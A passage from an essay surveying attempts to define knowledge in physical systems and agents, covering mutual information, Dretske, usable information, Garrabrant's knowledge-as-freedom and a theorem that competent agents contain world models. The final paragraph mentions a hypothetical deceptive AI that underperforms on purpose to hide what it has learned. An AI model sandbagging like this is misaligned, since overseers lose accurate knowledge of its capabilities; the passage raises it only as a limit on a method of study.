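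The method fails when the crew keeps the map as a computer file. The bits still depend on the coastline, but the layout of the memory cells looks nothing like a coast. An investigator could try more complicated pairings of cells with places, but if any pairing is allowed, almost any sufficiently varied object will match almost any scene at a given moment. The investigator therefore can't tell from a single snapshot whether a match is a map in an unfamiliar code or a coincidence, and has to see how the region changes when the rest of the system is different.

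### Mutual information

Information theory has a standard measure for this. The entropy of a variable X, written H(X), is the average uncertainty about its value. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible values, where p is the probability of each, and its unit is the bit. A variable with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with four has 2 bits. The mutual information between X and Y is

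I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y),

where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair. If the variables are independent, the pair is as uncertain as its parts together and the mutual information is zero. Otherwise it is the number of bits by which learning X reduces the uncertainty about Y.

In Flint's second definition, knowledge accumulates in a region when the region's mutual information with the rest of the system increases. Suppose a computer in the container uses a camera to find an object and stores its location. An investigator could set up the container many times with the object in different places and would find that the computer's physical configuration comes to vary with the object's position. The investigator would not need to know the code, or even that the device is a computer.

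A machine does not score higher on this measure for working something out. For example, suppose a corridor has a switch at each end and a lamp that is on exactly when the switches are in different positions. All four combinations of switch positions are equally likely. One machine records both positions, and another stores only a conclusion about the lamp.

| Switch A | Switch B | Lamp | Recording | Model |
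|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Down | Off | 00 | 0 |
| Down | Up | On | 01 | 1 |
| Up | Down | On | 10 | 1 |
| Up | Up | Off | 11 | 0 |

The recording has an entropy of 2 bits and the lamp 1 bit. Their joint entropy is also 2 bits, because the recording determines the state of the lamp. The mutual information between the recording and the lamp is therefore 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 bit. For the model it is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. The two machines score the same, although only the model has computed whether the lamp is on. If the question is about both switches rather than the lamp, the recording scores 2 bits and the model 1.

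Flint gives a more extreme counterexample. The light that reaches the camera also reaches the computer's case, where it disturbs electrons and chemical bonds. Over time the case might acquire as much information about the object as the computer has. A rock orbiting the Earth also accumulates information about human affairs from light reflected off the planet, but nobody would call this knowledge.

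One reply is that the rock's surface also depends on many other influences. If these are unknown and vary at random, they may hide the imprint, just as the position of switch A alone gives no information about the lamp when switch B is equally likely to be up or down. This may lower the rock's score, but a clean recording would still score high. The measure also fails for self-knowledge. The mutual information between anything and itself is its entropy, so the measure counts a rock as a perfect map of itself, while a computer that examines its own processor under an electron microscope and draws the circuit does not raise its score.

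### Dretske's account

The philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of knowledge on information in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). Mutual information is an average over many cases and does not determine what a particular signal indicates, so Dretske defined the content of a single signal. A signal carries the information that P if the probability of P is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that knowledge alone. In his theory, a person knows that P if the information that P causes or sustains their belief that P.

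Dretske required a probability of exactly 1 because information should not be lost when it is passed on. If 0.95 were enough, a message could pass through ten links that each met the standard and be right only about 60 per cent of the time. The requirement also rules out Gettier cases. The hospital's old directory left open the possibility that the head of cardiology worked on another floor, so it did not carry the information that the office was on the third. But hardly any real signal makes a proposition certain unless we set aside some possibilities, such as a broken instrument. He treated stable conditions of the channel as a fixed background, and deciding what belongs to that background is much the same problem as choosing the possible situations in epistemic logic.

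Dretske's most useful idea for Flint's question is his distinction between two forms in which a signal can carry a fact. A photograph of a cup of coffee shows that there is coffee in the cup, but it also shows the shape of the cup and how full it is. Dretske called this analogue form. The sentence "there is coffee in the cup" carries the fact in digital form, with nothing more specific about the cup. He thought that forming a belief partly involves converting information from analogue to digital form, which loses some of it. In the corridor, the recording carries the lamp's state in analogue form and the model carries it in digital form. On this account, the conversion that made the model useful also lowered its score about the switches.

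Information in digital form is not always usable, however. A freshly encrypted message that the lamp is on may carry no other fact about the corridor, but a machine without the key cannot use it. Dretske's definition of knowledge also requires belief, and Flint could not assume that a region of unlabelled matter has beliefs.

### Recording and modelling

Flint next tried to exclude the rock by counting as knowledge only information in a form that a machine could readily process. *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers* groups the detailed physical configurations of a system into coarser ones. A grouping is a digital abstraction layer if the current group is enough to predict the next group. For example, the electrons in a computer's memory cell can be arranged in a vast number of ways, but engineers group these arrangements into "high" and "low". Anyone who knows which cells are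 high can predict the computer's next step without tracking individual electrons. DNA has four such groups at each position, one for each base, so each position stores two bits.

The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple fixed rule, is a purer case. Somebody has built a pattern in it that runs a larger copy of the game, whose cells are each made of many thousands of small ones. The current pattern of large cells determines the next. If we instead grouped configurations by whether each row has an odd or even number of active small cells, the group alone would not determine what happens next.

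Flint's third definition equates knowledge with the mutual information between the coarse configurations of such a layer in a region and the detailed configurations of the whole system. This definition includes what a computer, a genome or a brain stores, and is meant to exclude the traces that stray light leaves in a rock.

A camera that only records is a counterexample to this definition. Its memory is a digital abstraction layer and contains at least as much information about its surroundings as a system that turns the same images into a model. Processing stored data X cannot add information about the surroundings Y, because no new observations come in. The data processing inequality states this formally as I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y) for any function t. A vacuum cleaner that replaced its videos with a theory of its owner's psychology would gain no information by this measure and would usually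 lose some. Flint accepts that a recorder has some knowledge, but he finds it strange that working out a model could never increase it.

A reader also found a mathematical flaw. The coarse configuration of a region is a function of the detailed configuration of the whole system, since the system includes the region. The mutual information between them therefore equals the entropy of the coarse configuration, whatever it represents. A memory full of random digits would score as highly as a memory of the same size full of observations. Flint had hoped the layers would solve the problem of self-knowledge, but he conceded that they do not. Measuring information only about the rest of the system would stop random digits from counting as knowledge, but it would also exclude self-knowledge.

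### Moving a go-kart to another track

Because a machine can act on a model more readily than on a recording, Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, looks for knowledge in how an agent's performance depends on its environment. He begins with a computer that has only enough power to send one message to a satellite. At first the computer does about equally well wherever the satellite is, because it still has time to search. As it narrows down the position, it commits to an estimate, and just before transmitting it will succeed only if that estimate is correct.

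Learning to use a search engine has a similar effect on a person who grew up without technology. She can now cope with far more of modern life, but she would do worse than before in a world where search engines gave false answers. On this view, knowledge helps an agent succeed in some possible worlds but not in others.

The go-kart test makes this measurable. A computer with a camera steers a go-kart and plans each turn as it approaches. Just as the go-kart enters a right turn, the experimenter freezes the world and replaces the turn with a left one. The go-kart has already begun to steer right, so it takes the left turn worse than if it had approached it normally. A second go-kart drives straight until it hits a wall, then corrects itself and carries on, whether or not the turn is swapped. Suppose the times are as follows.

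| Go-kart | Left turn approached normally | Left turn swapped in | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans with a camera | 6 seconds | 9 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Drives until it hits a wall | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | None |
| Drives until it hits a wall, but records everything | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | None |

In the general version, the experimenter moves an agent without warning from its environment to many similar ones. The agent's loss in each is the performance it would have achieved if it had been there from the start, minus its performance after the move. The average loss measures how much knowledge the agent had accumulated about the first environment. The test correctly classifies the go-kart that only records, which was a counterexample to the definitions based on mutual information.

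But performance can also drop for other reasons. A go-kart that wore out its tyres on a rough track would do worse on smoother tracks than one that started there, but worn tyres are not knowledge. If glare made the planning go-kart prepare for a hairpin bend that did not exist, it would carry that mistake to the other tracks and lose time there too. The test measures commitment, so to identify knowledge it must at least also require that the agent does well in its actual situation. Flint does note that an agent's knowledge is accurate only if the situation in which it would do best is the actual one.

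Flint's own counterexample is a ship that draws an accurate map of a coast and sinks before anyone uses it. No action ever depends on the map, so the test detects no knowledge. Flint imagines that the ship is sailing into a storm that is certain to destroy it, which rules out the reply that the crew might have survived and used the map. Even so, the ship seems to have been accumulating knowledge until it sank. A natural remedy is to ask what the agent could do with its information. A comment by the researcher John Wentworth suggests this approach by treating a lack of information as a limit on the actions an agent can choose.

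### Interpretation, rocks and short programs

Several readers of the series thought it was a mistake to look for knowledge in an object by itself. Chris Leong argued that a collection of particles represents something only under an interpretation, and that whether a storage device contains knowledge depends on which interpretations are available around it. Charlie Steiner similarly argued that people count the ship's map as knowledge because they expect that someone can read maps, so a definition has to include a model of the possible readers.

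Flint agreed that knowledge is relative to a goal, but asked whether there is really no objective difference between an ordinary rock and an alien artefact made so that any intelligent species could decode its account of the universe. The obvious difference is that the artefact is easier to read, but making this precise requires specifying how intelligent the reader is, since a sufficiently intelligent one might work out chemistry from the rock.

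One reader, duck_master, accepted the result about the rock. In duck_master's view, the rock has knowledge of human affairs when it is considered in every quantum detail, but as an ordinary solid object it has knowledge only of such things as its rough chemical make-up and larger fractures. Another reader asked how knowledge could then ever be absent. duck_master answered that it is never wholly absent, but that an object lacks knowledge of a particular fact when nothing in the object is related to that fact. This position is consistent, but it gives up the contrast Flint needed between a machine with videos and a machine with a theory.

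To restore the contrast, duck_master proposed that knowledge is ready for action when its representation is simple enough. A computer that stored only cryptographic hashes of what it saw, which nobody can practically reverse, could not act on them. Flint replied with the example of a piece of wood on which someone has carved the moon's position night after night. The carvings are simple, but they do not enable people to do what a textbook of Newtonian mechanics enables them to do, even if the textbook is stored in a more complicated way.

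Chloe Thompson tried to measure simplicity by the length of programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, K(x), is the length of the shortest computer program that prints x, and K(x|r) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given r as input. On her proposal, the knowledge about x in an object with state r is K(x) − K(x|r), which is large if r makes x much easier to specify. Unlike mutual information, this measure applies to a single object without a probability distribution. It also counts a randomly drawn dot on a map as knowledge if the dot happens to mark the right place. Thompson saw this as an advantage, because one could assess an inscribed rock from space without knowing its history, though anyone who wants to exclude lucky guesses will disagree.

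Thompson soon withdrew the proposal because a short program can take an impractically long time to run. Suppose x is a prime of 300 digits and r is its product with a larger prime. A few lines of code that try every divisor will eventually print x, so K(x|r) is tiny, and the product scores almost as highly as a sheet of paper with x written on it. She had also found that the average of her measure is close to ordinary mutual information, so the rock would score as before.

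### Information that a bounded reader can use

Mutual information does not account for limits on what the reader can compute. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would reveal the plans, but they are of little use to anyone who cannot break the code.

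Their definition specifies the reader by a set V of prediction rules that the reader is able to use. Each rule f takes an input x and assigns probabilities to the possible answers y. The remaining uncertainty about Y given X is the lowest average penalty that any rule in V can achieve, where the penalty is −log₂ of the probability that the rule gave to the true answer:

H_V(Y|X) = the minimum, over f in V, of the average of −log₂ f[x](y).

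H_V(Y) is the same quantity as H_V(Y|X), but for a reader without an input. The usable information from X to Y is the difference, I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X). The reader must be able to ignore the input, so this difference is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information.

Suppose a reader of the corridor data can examine only one stored bit. Either bit of the recording leaves the lamp equally likely to be on or off, so the recording's usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. The model's single bit determines whether the lamp is on, so its usable information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. A machine that compares the two switches and stores the result therefore raises the usable information from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit. Usable information can increase through computation, a property Flint found lacking in his second and third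 definitions.

The measure also depends on direction. A reader with ordinary computing power gets much usable information about a product from its two prime factors, but almost none about the factors from the product. Xu and colleagues also prove that one can reliably estimate usable information from a sample if the set V is not too complex, whereas mutual information is hard to estimate for complicated data. In tasks such as reconstructing gene networks, their measure did better than approximations to mutual information.

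More recent work applies the idea to trained systems. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses it to compare the internal representations of networks, and points out that a representation may contain a lot of information about an answer but encode it in such a tangled way that little of it is usable. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also describes a version for single cases, which is negative when the predictor would have done better without the input. The out-of-date hospital directory would have a negative score on who runs cardiology. It could still have a positive score on which floor the head of cardiology works, because that answer happens to be right, so usable information does not exclude Gettier cases.

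Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure something slightly different, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing time can extract from data. Among programs that run within the time limit, they look for the one that minimizes the program's length plus the number of bits needed to specify the data using that program. The program's length is the "epiplexity" of the data, and the remaining bits are noise for this learner.

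Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a simple rule. With a rule that produces repetitive patterns, the models soon learned all there was to learn. With a chaotic rule, they made no progress. With a third rule, whose behaviour is complicated but partly predictable, they kept improving throughout training, and epiplexity was high only for this rule. In all three cases the starting row determines the final row, so by the usual measures the computation creates no new information. The same measures imply that AlphaZero, which learned superhuman chess from the rules and games against itself, acquired almost no information, a conclusion Finzi and colleagues regard as plainly wrong.

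*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) treats usable information and epiplexity as complementary, and they do measure different things in Flint's problem. Epiplexity separates learnable structure from noise regardless of subject matter, so a high value would not show whether a vacuum cleaner had learned about furniture or about its owner. Usable information is about a chosen question. It distinguishes the recorder from the model, and it includes the information in the map on the sinking ship, because a sailor could have used the map even though none did.

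The drawback of usable information is that somebody has to choose the reader. If V represents a powerful computer, the recorder again scores as highly as the model. For Flint's purposes, the reader should be the rest of the machine, limited to what it can compute in the time it has. An investigator then has to decide which part of the machine stores information and which part reads it, but Flint wanted a definition that made no such assumption about structure. The calculation also needs a probability for each situation the machine might be in, and the physics of a single closed system does not provide these probabilities. These requirements depart seriously from his original aim, but usable information handles more of his examples than any of the four definitions he tried.

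### Information as a necessary condition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, argued from physics that nothing can reliably acquire true beliefs without evidence. His essay on "engines of cognition" uses Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that controls a small door between two chambers of gas. By letting fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, the demon would heat one chamber and cool the other without doing any work. If it could guess the molecules' speeds correctly without interacting with them, one could turn warm water into ice cubes and electricity. That would violate the second law of thermodynamics. Accurate beliefs therefore require some physical interaction with what they represent, and that interaction produces mutual information.

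The argument concerns reliable success and does not rule out a single lucky guess. It also applies only to facts that could have been otherwise. The fact that 8,633 is 89 times 97 holds in every situation, so its entropy is zero and nothing can have mutual information with it. In epistemic logic, by contrast, every agent knows it. Neither result distinguishes a machine that has done the multiplication from one that has not. However, a bounded reader's general ability to factor numbers does affect usable information.

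Flint agrees with Yudkowsky that information is necessary for knowledge, but thinks his own examples show that information is not sufficient. None of the four definitions he considered satisfied him. He says people ordinarily use "knowledge" to mean evidence organised and compressed into a form that helps in planning for a variety of goals. A physical definition based on that meaning would also have to identify goals and plans in a region of unlabelled matter, and he could not say how to do that.

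## Knowledge as freedom to act on a fact

Flint looked for goals and plans in unlabelled matter. In February 2018, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a definition of knowledge that starts instead from an agent with choices to make (*Knowledge is Freedom*, Garrabrant, 2018). It defines what the agent knows by which facts the agent could let those choices depend on. Roughly, an agent knows whether the sky is blue if it is free to do one thing when the sky is blue and another when it is not.

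To make this exact, let E be the set of possible environments and A the set of actions. A policy p gives an action in A for each environment in E, and P is the set of policies that the agent could carry out. A fact is a function φ that assigns each environment its answer to some question. To form a conditional policy on the fact, pick a policy from P for each possible answer, and write c(f) for the one picked for the answer f. The conditional policy p_c finds the answer in the actual environment and does what the policy picked for that answer would do:

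p_c(e) = c(φ(e))(e).

The agent knows the fact φ if p_c is in P for every choice of policies, that is, if P is closed under conditionals on φ. A conditional policy is like an "if" statement in a program, such as "if the sky is blue, press the red button, otherwise press the green one".

Suppose a machine sorts parcels numbered 1 to 4 by pushing each one left or right. The environment is the number on the parcel, and we can write a policy as four letters. For example, LLRR means pushing parcels 1 and 2 left and parcels 3 and 4 right. There are 2⁴ = 16 policies. The machine's sensor detects only whether the number is odd or even, so the machine has to treat 1 like 3 and 2 like 4. It can carry out only four of the 16 policies: LLLL, LRLR, RLRL and RRRR.

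By the definition, this machine knows whether the number is odd. Every policy pushes 1 and 3 the same way, and 2 and 4 the same way, so using one policy for odd parcels and another for even ones always gives one of the four policies. But the machine does not know whether the number is greater than 2. If we pick RRRR for numbers greater than 2 and LLLL for the others, the conditional policy is LLRR, which the machine cannot carry out.

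The definition does not mention belief, justification or anything stored inside the machine, so it would apply whether the machine used a computer or an arrangement of rails.

### Agreement with epistemic logic

Epistemic logic gives the same results for this machine. The two definitions agree whenever only a lack of information restricts the agent's policies. Suppose the environments fall into groups, and the agent cannot tell apart environments in the same group. Suppose also that it has at least two actions and can carry out exactly those policies that assign one action to each group. Then the agent knows a fact in Garrabrant's sense if and only if the fact has the same answer throughout each group.

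To prove the first half, suppose the fact has a single answer throughout each group. Within any one group, a conditional policy then follows just one of the policies we picked. That policy gives a single action in the group, so the conditional policy does too, and the agent can carry it out. To prove the second half, suppose two environments in the same group have different answers. If we pick "always push left" for one of those answers and "always push right" for all the others, the conditional policy gives both actions within that group, so the agent cannot carry it out.

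In these cases, an agent knows a fact in Garrabrant's sense if it knows the answer, in the epistemic logic sense, in every environment. This is a demanding condition. When the digital thermometer reads 20, it knows in the epistemic logic sense that the room is above freezing. When it reads 0, it does not know whether the room is above freezing. By Garrabrant's definition, the thermometer therefore does not know whether the room is above freezing, because it has no policy that responds correctly at every temperature.

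John Wentworth reached the same set of policies from economics, in a comment on one of Flint's posts. His example is a medieval smith who would like to treat iron differently depending on its composition. Economists usually describe such a person as choosing an action based on his information. Wentworth instead lets the smith choose an action for every possible world and treats missing information as another constraint, like a budget or a limit on how many ploughs he can make from a given amount of iron. If the smith cannot tell two kinds of iron apart, he has to treat them the same way. Giving him a piece of paper whose symbols vary with the iron's composition could remove that constraint.

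This makes it possible to put a price on knowledge. Suppose two kinds of iron are equally likely. Slow cooling yields tools worth 10 coins from the first kind and 2 from the second, while fast cooling yields tools worth 4 from the first and 8 from the second. Without the paper, either treatment yields 6 coins on average. With it, the smith can choose the better treatment each time and average 9, so the paper is worth 3 coins to him. The calculation uses probabilities and prices, neither of which appears in Garrabrant's definition.

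### From actions to knowledge

In *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, Moses (2016) proves that an agent required to act only when a certain fact is true must know that fact whenever it acts. One of his examples is a cash machine that must pay only customers who have enough money in their accounts. Alice has enough, but the machine turns her away because it cannot contact the rest of the bank that day. The bank's rule does not mention knowledge, but a machine that follows it must know, whenever it pays, that the customer has the money.

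Moses calls an action "conscious" if the agent's local state determines whether the agent performs it. The term does not imply awareness. He proves that if an agent performs a conscious action only when some condition holds, then it performs the action only when it knows that the condition holds. Suppose the machine must pay only customers who have the money, but it pays one without knowing that she has it. By the definition of knowledge in epistemic logic, there is a possible situation in which the machine has the same local state but the customer does not have the money. Since the local state determines whether the machine pays, it pays in that situation too, which breaks the rule.

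The proof about the two generals relied on a step of this kind. Moses generalises it, showing that any set of agents that must act simultaneously needs common knowledge of every condition that any of their actions depends on. If three agents must instead act in a fixed order, the third must know that the second knew that the first knew that the condition for the first action held.

An investigator can use the theorem to infer knowledge from behaviour. If a robot switches off a security camera only when the room is empty, it knows the room is empty when it does so. However, "only" covers every possible situation, so a thousand trials without a mistake would not establish that the robot meets this condition. Moses also considers a legal system that jails only guilty people, and concludes that its judges must know those people are guilty. Real courts sometimes jail innocent people, so the theorem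 does not show that real judges know a defendant is guilty, even when they jail the right person.

The cash machine has to do much less than Garrabrant's definition requires. It only has to make one action depend on one condition, and it may refuse any number of customers who have the money. An agent that knows a fact in Garrabrant's sense can follow any one of its policies if the fact holds and any other if it doesn't.

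### Knowing one's own action

The two approaches differ on whether an agent knows what it is doing. In Moses's setting, an agent that performs a conscious action always knows it is doing so, because it performs the same action in every situation it cannot distinguish from the actual one. Garrabrant argues that an agent with a choice of actions never knows which one it takes.

He considers an agent that is part of its environment, so the agent's action is a fact about the environment. Suppose the agent could carry out both "always go left" and "always go right". If it knew its own action, it could also carry out any policy that chooses between these two based on that action, including "if I go left, go right, and otherwise go left". But no consistent environment contains an agent that does this, so the agent cannot carry out the policy and, by the definition, does not know its own action.

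Moses and Garrabrant disagree because they ask the question at different times. Moses takes the agent's rules as fixed and asks what its local state implies. Garrabrant asks about an agent that still has several policies open to it. In the discussion under his post, he connected the result with the intuition that someone who knows what she will do has already decided. The argument requires both constant policies to be available, so it no longer applies once the agent has only one policy left.

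It may still seem absurd to deny that a woman pouring tea knows she is pouring tea. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe called this "practical knowledge" and thought it differed in form from ordinary knowledge of the world. Campbell, in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, suggests that practical knowledge involves intention as ordinary knowledge involves belief. Someone who accepts this distinction can agree with Garrabrant that an agent cannot use its own action as information when choosing that action, and still say that the woman knows what she is doing.

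Garrabrant later built his definition into a more general theory. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a Cartesian frame as a set of acts, a set of environment states, and a function that gives the possible world resulting from each pair of act and state. A frame can be written as a table with a row for each act and a column for each state.

| Act | Result in rain | Result in sunshine |
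|---|---|---|
| Take an umbrella | Umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |
| Leave it at home | No umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |
| Take it only in rain | Umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |
| Take it only in sunshine | No umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |

An agent can observe whether a proposition is true if, for any two of its acts, it has an act that gives the same result as the first when the proposition is true and the same result as the second when it is false. The agent in the table can observe whether it is raining, but an agent with only the first two acts cannot. An agent controls a proposition if one of its acts makes the proposition true and another makes it false, whatever the environment does. Both agents control whether they have an umbrella.

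In *Cartesian Frames*, a talk that introduced the theory, Garrabrant (2020) explained that an agent cannot both observe and control the same proposition. Suppose an agent could both observe and control whether it has an umbrella. It would then have an act that leaves it without an umbrella if it ends up with one, and with an umbrella if it ends up without one, which is a contradiction. An agent with complete control over the world can therefore observe nothing about it, whereas a bystander with a single act can observe everything. "Observe" evidently has a technical meaning here, close to "take as settled before choosing".

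The frames also let us choose where to draw the boundary between agent and environment. We can treat a football team as one agent, or treat a single player as the agent and her team-mates as part of her environment. A player may be able to observe where a team-mate runs even though the team as a whole controls that movement. Similarly, one component of a robot can know, in this sense, what another is about to do even if the robot as a whole cannot.

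### Partial knowledge

An agent can often use a fact in some ways without being able to condition on it in every way. Garrabrant describes several forms of this partial knowledge, and the table applies six of them to the sorting machine. In the rows on learning later and paying to learn, the machine makes two choices for each parcel, each with two options, which gives four combinations of actions and 4⁴ = 256 policies.

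| Form of partial knowledge | The sorting machine | Policies it can carry out |
|---|---|---|
| A coarser fact | Senses only whether the number is odd or even | 4 of 16 |
| A fact that is sometimes missing | Reads the number, but any label may be blank | 32 of 256 |
| An imperfect proxy | Reads the number, but a smudged 4 looks like a 3 | 16 of 32 |
| Learning later | Makes one choice, reads the number, then makes another | 32 of 256 |
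| Paying to learn | As above, but reads the number only if its first choice is to switch on a scanner | 18 of 256 |
| Limited time to think | Can work out whether the number is odd or whether it is greater than 2, but not both | 6 of 16 |

The hospital assistant relies on the name in the staff directory, an imperfect proxy for who heads the department. When the directory is out of date, the assistant has no policy that would respond to the new head. The definition therefore implies, as expected, that the assistant lacks knowledge in its Gettier case, provided that the possible environments include some with an outdated directory.

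The machine with limited time to think is a problem for the definition. It has the four policies that depend only on whether the number is odd, plus LLRR and RRLL, which depend on whether the number is greater than 2. It can therefore do everything the machine with the odd-or-even sensor can do, and more. Yet by the definition it does not know whether the number is odd, because following LLRR for odd numbers and LLLL for even ones gives the policy LLRL, which would require it to work out both facts. Garrabrant himself pointed out that extra options can destroy knowledge under this definition.

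A weaker condition avoids this problem. Under it, an agent can use a fact if, for every way of assigning an action to each answer, the agent has a policy that performs those actions. The machine with six policies can then use either fact, but not both at once, which seems right. Adding policies never makes an agent unable to use a fact it could use before. The condition also agrees with epistemic logic in the cases where Garrabrant's definition does.

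Garrabrant also suggests including in P only policies that the agent could compute. This seems a promising way to deal with logical omniscience about facts that vary between environments, but it cannot help with truths that hold in every environment. Conditioning on such a truth never produces a new policy, so every agent still knows that 8,633 is 89 times 97. As an example of a fact that varies, suppose each parcel's label shows the product of two different 300-digit primes, and consider the policy of pushing a parcel left exactly when the smaller prime ends in 1. Nobody has a practical way to follow this policy, so the machine does not know whether the smaller prime ends in 1, although by the definition from epistemic logic it knows this as soon as it reads the label.

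However, the number on the label determines the smaller prime, so the same policy is also a conditional policy on the number on the label. Since the machine cannot carry it out, the definition implies that the machine does not know the number it has just read. The weaker condition has the same defect. Under either definition, an agent that cannot work out everything that follows from the number does not know the number. A satisfactory account would have to let the machine know the number but not its factors.

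Unlike epistemic logic, Garrabrant's theory also has difficulty with facts about what the agent itself knows, because these depend on its set of available policies. The sorting machine has 16 conceivable policies, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sets of policies that might be available to it. But there are only four environments, so a fact about the environment can't distinguish all these sets. Garrabrant thought one would have to start with a restricted range of possible states of knowledge.

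### Fixed machines and commitments

According to the definition, a machine that can carry out only one policy knows everything, which Garrabrant admitted was weird. The machine has only that policy to pick for each possible answer, and combining a policy with itself changes nothing. A thermostat whose only possible policy is to switch on a heater below 20 degrees would therefore know who will win the next election.

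A reader proposed that the agent should also have to be able to demonstrate its knowledge. For any two answers to the question, there must be an environment with each answer and an available policy that acts differently in the two. A machine that can only push parcels left would then know nothing about their numbers. But the amended definition still gives the wrong result for a machine that can carry out only LRLR. Because this machine pushes parcel 1 left and parcel 4 right, it counts as knowing whether a number is greater than 2, even though it responds only to whether the number is odd. Under the weaker condition of being able to use a fact, the machine cannot use even whether the number is odd, because it cannot carry out RLRL. This result is harsh, but it fits the idea that knowledge is a kind of freedom, which a machine with one fixed response lacks.

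An agent can also lose knowledge by making a commitment. If the machine with the odd-or-even sensor rules out the policy RLRL, it still has LLLL, LRLR and RRRR. Following RRRR for odd numbers and LLLL for even ones would amount to RLRL, which is no longer available. The machine therefore no longer knows whether the number is odd, even though its sensor works as well as before. If it then rules out two more policies, it knows everything under this definition, because only one policy is left and combining it with itself gives the same policy.

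Garrabrant noted that ordinary commitments of the form "if you do X, I will do Y" do not have this effect. For example, if the machine commits itself to pushing all even parcels right, it keeps LRLR and RRRR, and combining these according to whether the number is odd always gives one of the two again. But under the weaker condition, the machine does lose the use of the fact, because it can no longer carry out LLLL. So neither version handles both limited thinking time and commitments well.

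John Hyman's account avoids this problem with commitments. He holds that knowing a fact is the ability to be guided by it, that is, to act, think or feel something with that fact as one's reason. People keep abilities they have decided never to use, so a doctor who has promised not to act on a patient's secret still knows it. Campbell builds on Hyman's account, and Hetherington, in *Knowledge as Potential for Action*, goes further by arguing that all knowledge of truths is knowledge of how to act.

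Hyman's account also requires that the fact itself be the agent's reason, which excludes many lucky successes. Gettier's Smith might bet that the man who gets the job has ten coins in his pocket, but he would do so because of what he believes about Jones, without considering the coins in his own pocket. The case of Henry and the barns is harder for the account. If Henry stops to photograph the one real barn, it seems natural to say that he stops because there is a barn there, but most philosophers deny that he knows this. Applying the account to machines also requires deciding when a fact is a system's reason for doing something. The temperature of a room explains why a thermostat switches on the heater, yet few people would call it the thermostat's reason.

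### What an agent could have done

Every version of this approach depends on what the agent could do, and Garrabrant said he did not know what "could" meant. He found it annoying that his definition was tied to something as confusing as free will, though he suspected this was unavoidable. A machine that runs a fixed program follows one policy, and it is unclear in what sense it could have followed another.

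In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) trace the difficulty to traditional theories of rational action, which treat an agent as if it acted on its environment from outside. A real agent is part of its environment and has to reason about itself as one more physical thing. Cartesian frames do not explain "could" either, since Garrabrant and colleagues assume from the start that an agent can freely choose among its acts.

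*Knowledge is Freedom* does not explain how Garrabrant's definition relates to probability or proof, but a comment under the post suggests a way to connect them. The environments would be those the agent considers possible, the agent "could" do whatever an underlying proof process has not ruled out, and probabilities would express how much the agent cares about each remaining possibility. This proposal has not been worked out, but it might help with the factors of 8,633, because an agent that had not yet done the multiplication could treat the wrong answers as possible environments.

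When a reader asked why anyone would define knowledge in terms of choice, Garrabrant replied that a theory of what to believe cannot come before a theory of what to do. In a world where people can do magic if and only if they believe they can, for example, they ought to believe it because of what the belief would achieve. Another commenter objected that this world rewards people for their internal states instead of their decisions, and that no theory of decision can succeed in a world that can punish people for using it. Garrabrant's better argument, which the objector accepted as strong, was that a thinker has to decide what to think about, such as which theorem to try to prove next, so its decisions are bound to affect its beliefs.

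"Could" can have a more practical meaning for the many trained agents that take a goal as an input. The policies such an agent could follow are those it would follow if given other goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if such an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, its choices reveal how its environment works.

Their environments have a finite number of states, and P is the probability that a given action in one state leads to another. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching a certain state eventually or at the very next moment, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. Suppose that, for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then one can calculate an estimate of P from the agent's policy,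 with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 for a depth of 51 and 0.053 for a depth of 201.

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot can push a heavy door that opens on 30 per cent of attempts. The investigator tells it either to beep and then push the door 50 times with at most k openings, or to flash a light and then push the door 50 times with more than k openings. If k is 5, a competent robot will flash its light, because more than five openings are very likely. If k is 25, it will beep. It switches when k is around 15, which is 30 per cent of 50. The investigator therefore learns the probability from whether the robot beeps or flashes its light, without examining its internals or watching the door.

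Richens and colleagues also found in experiments that the method's average error fell as agents learned to achieve deeper goals, and that it recovered accurate models even from agents that were much less competent than the theorem assumes. They prove that nothing useful about P can be recovered from agents that pursue only immediate results, and competent agents may still be ignorant of rare events. The original theorem assumed an agent that sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, although the estimates are less accurate for agents that act at random.

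According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers still use the term "world model" for many different things, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it only for an approximation to the probabilities P. They show that the agent's policy determines this approximation, so the agent need not store it as a separate model. The theorem does not depend on how the agent acquired its policy. It would apply even to an agent that found a good policy by accident, so it does not distinguish knowledge from a belief that is true only by luck.

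The theorem also applies only to agents that pursue the goals they are given. Flint's deceptive vacuum cleaner could do badly on purpose at any task that would reveal what it had learned about people. An investigator who relied on its choices would then get false estimates and could not use the theorem to detect the error.

### Wider options and narrower success

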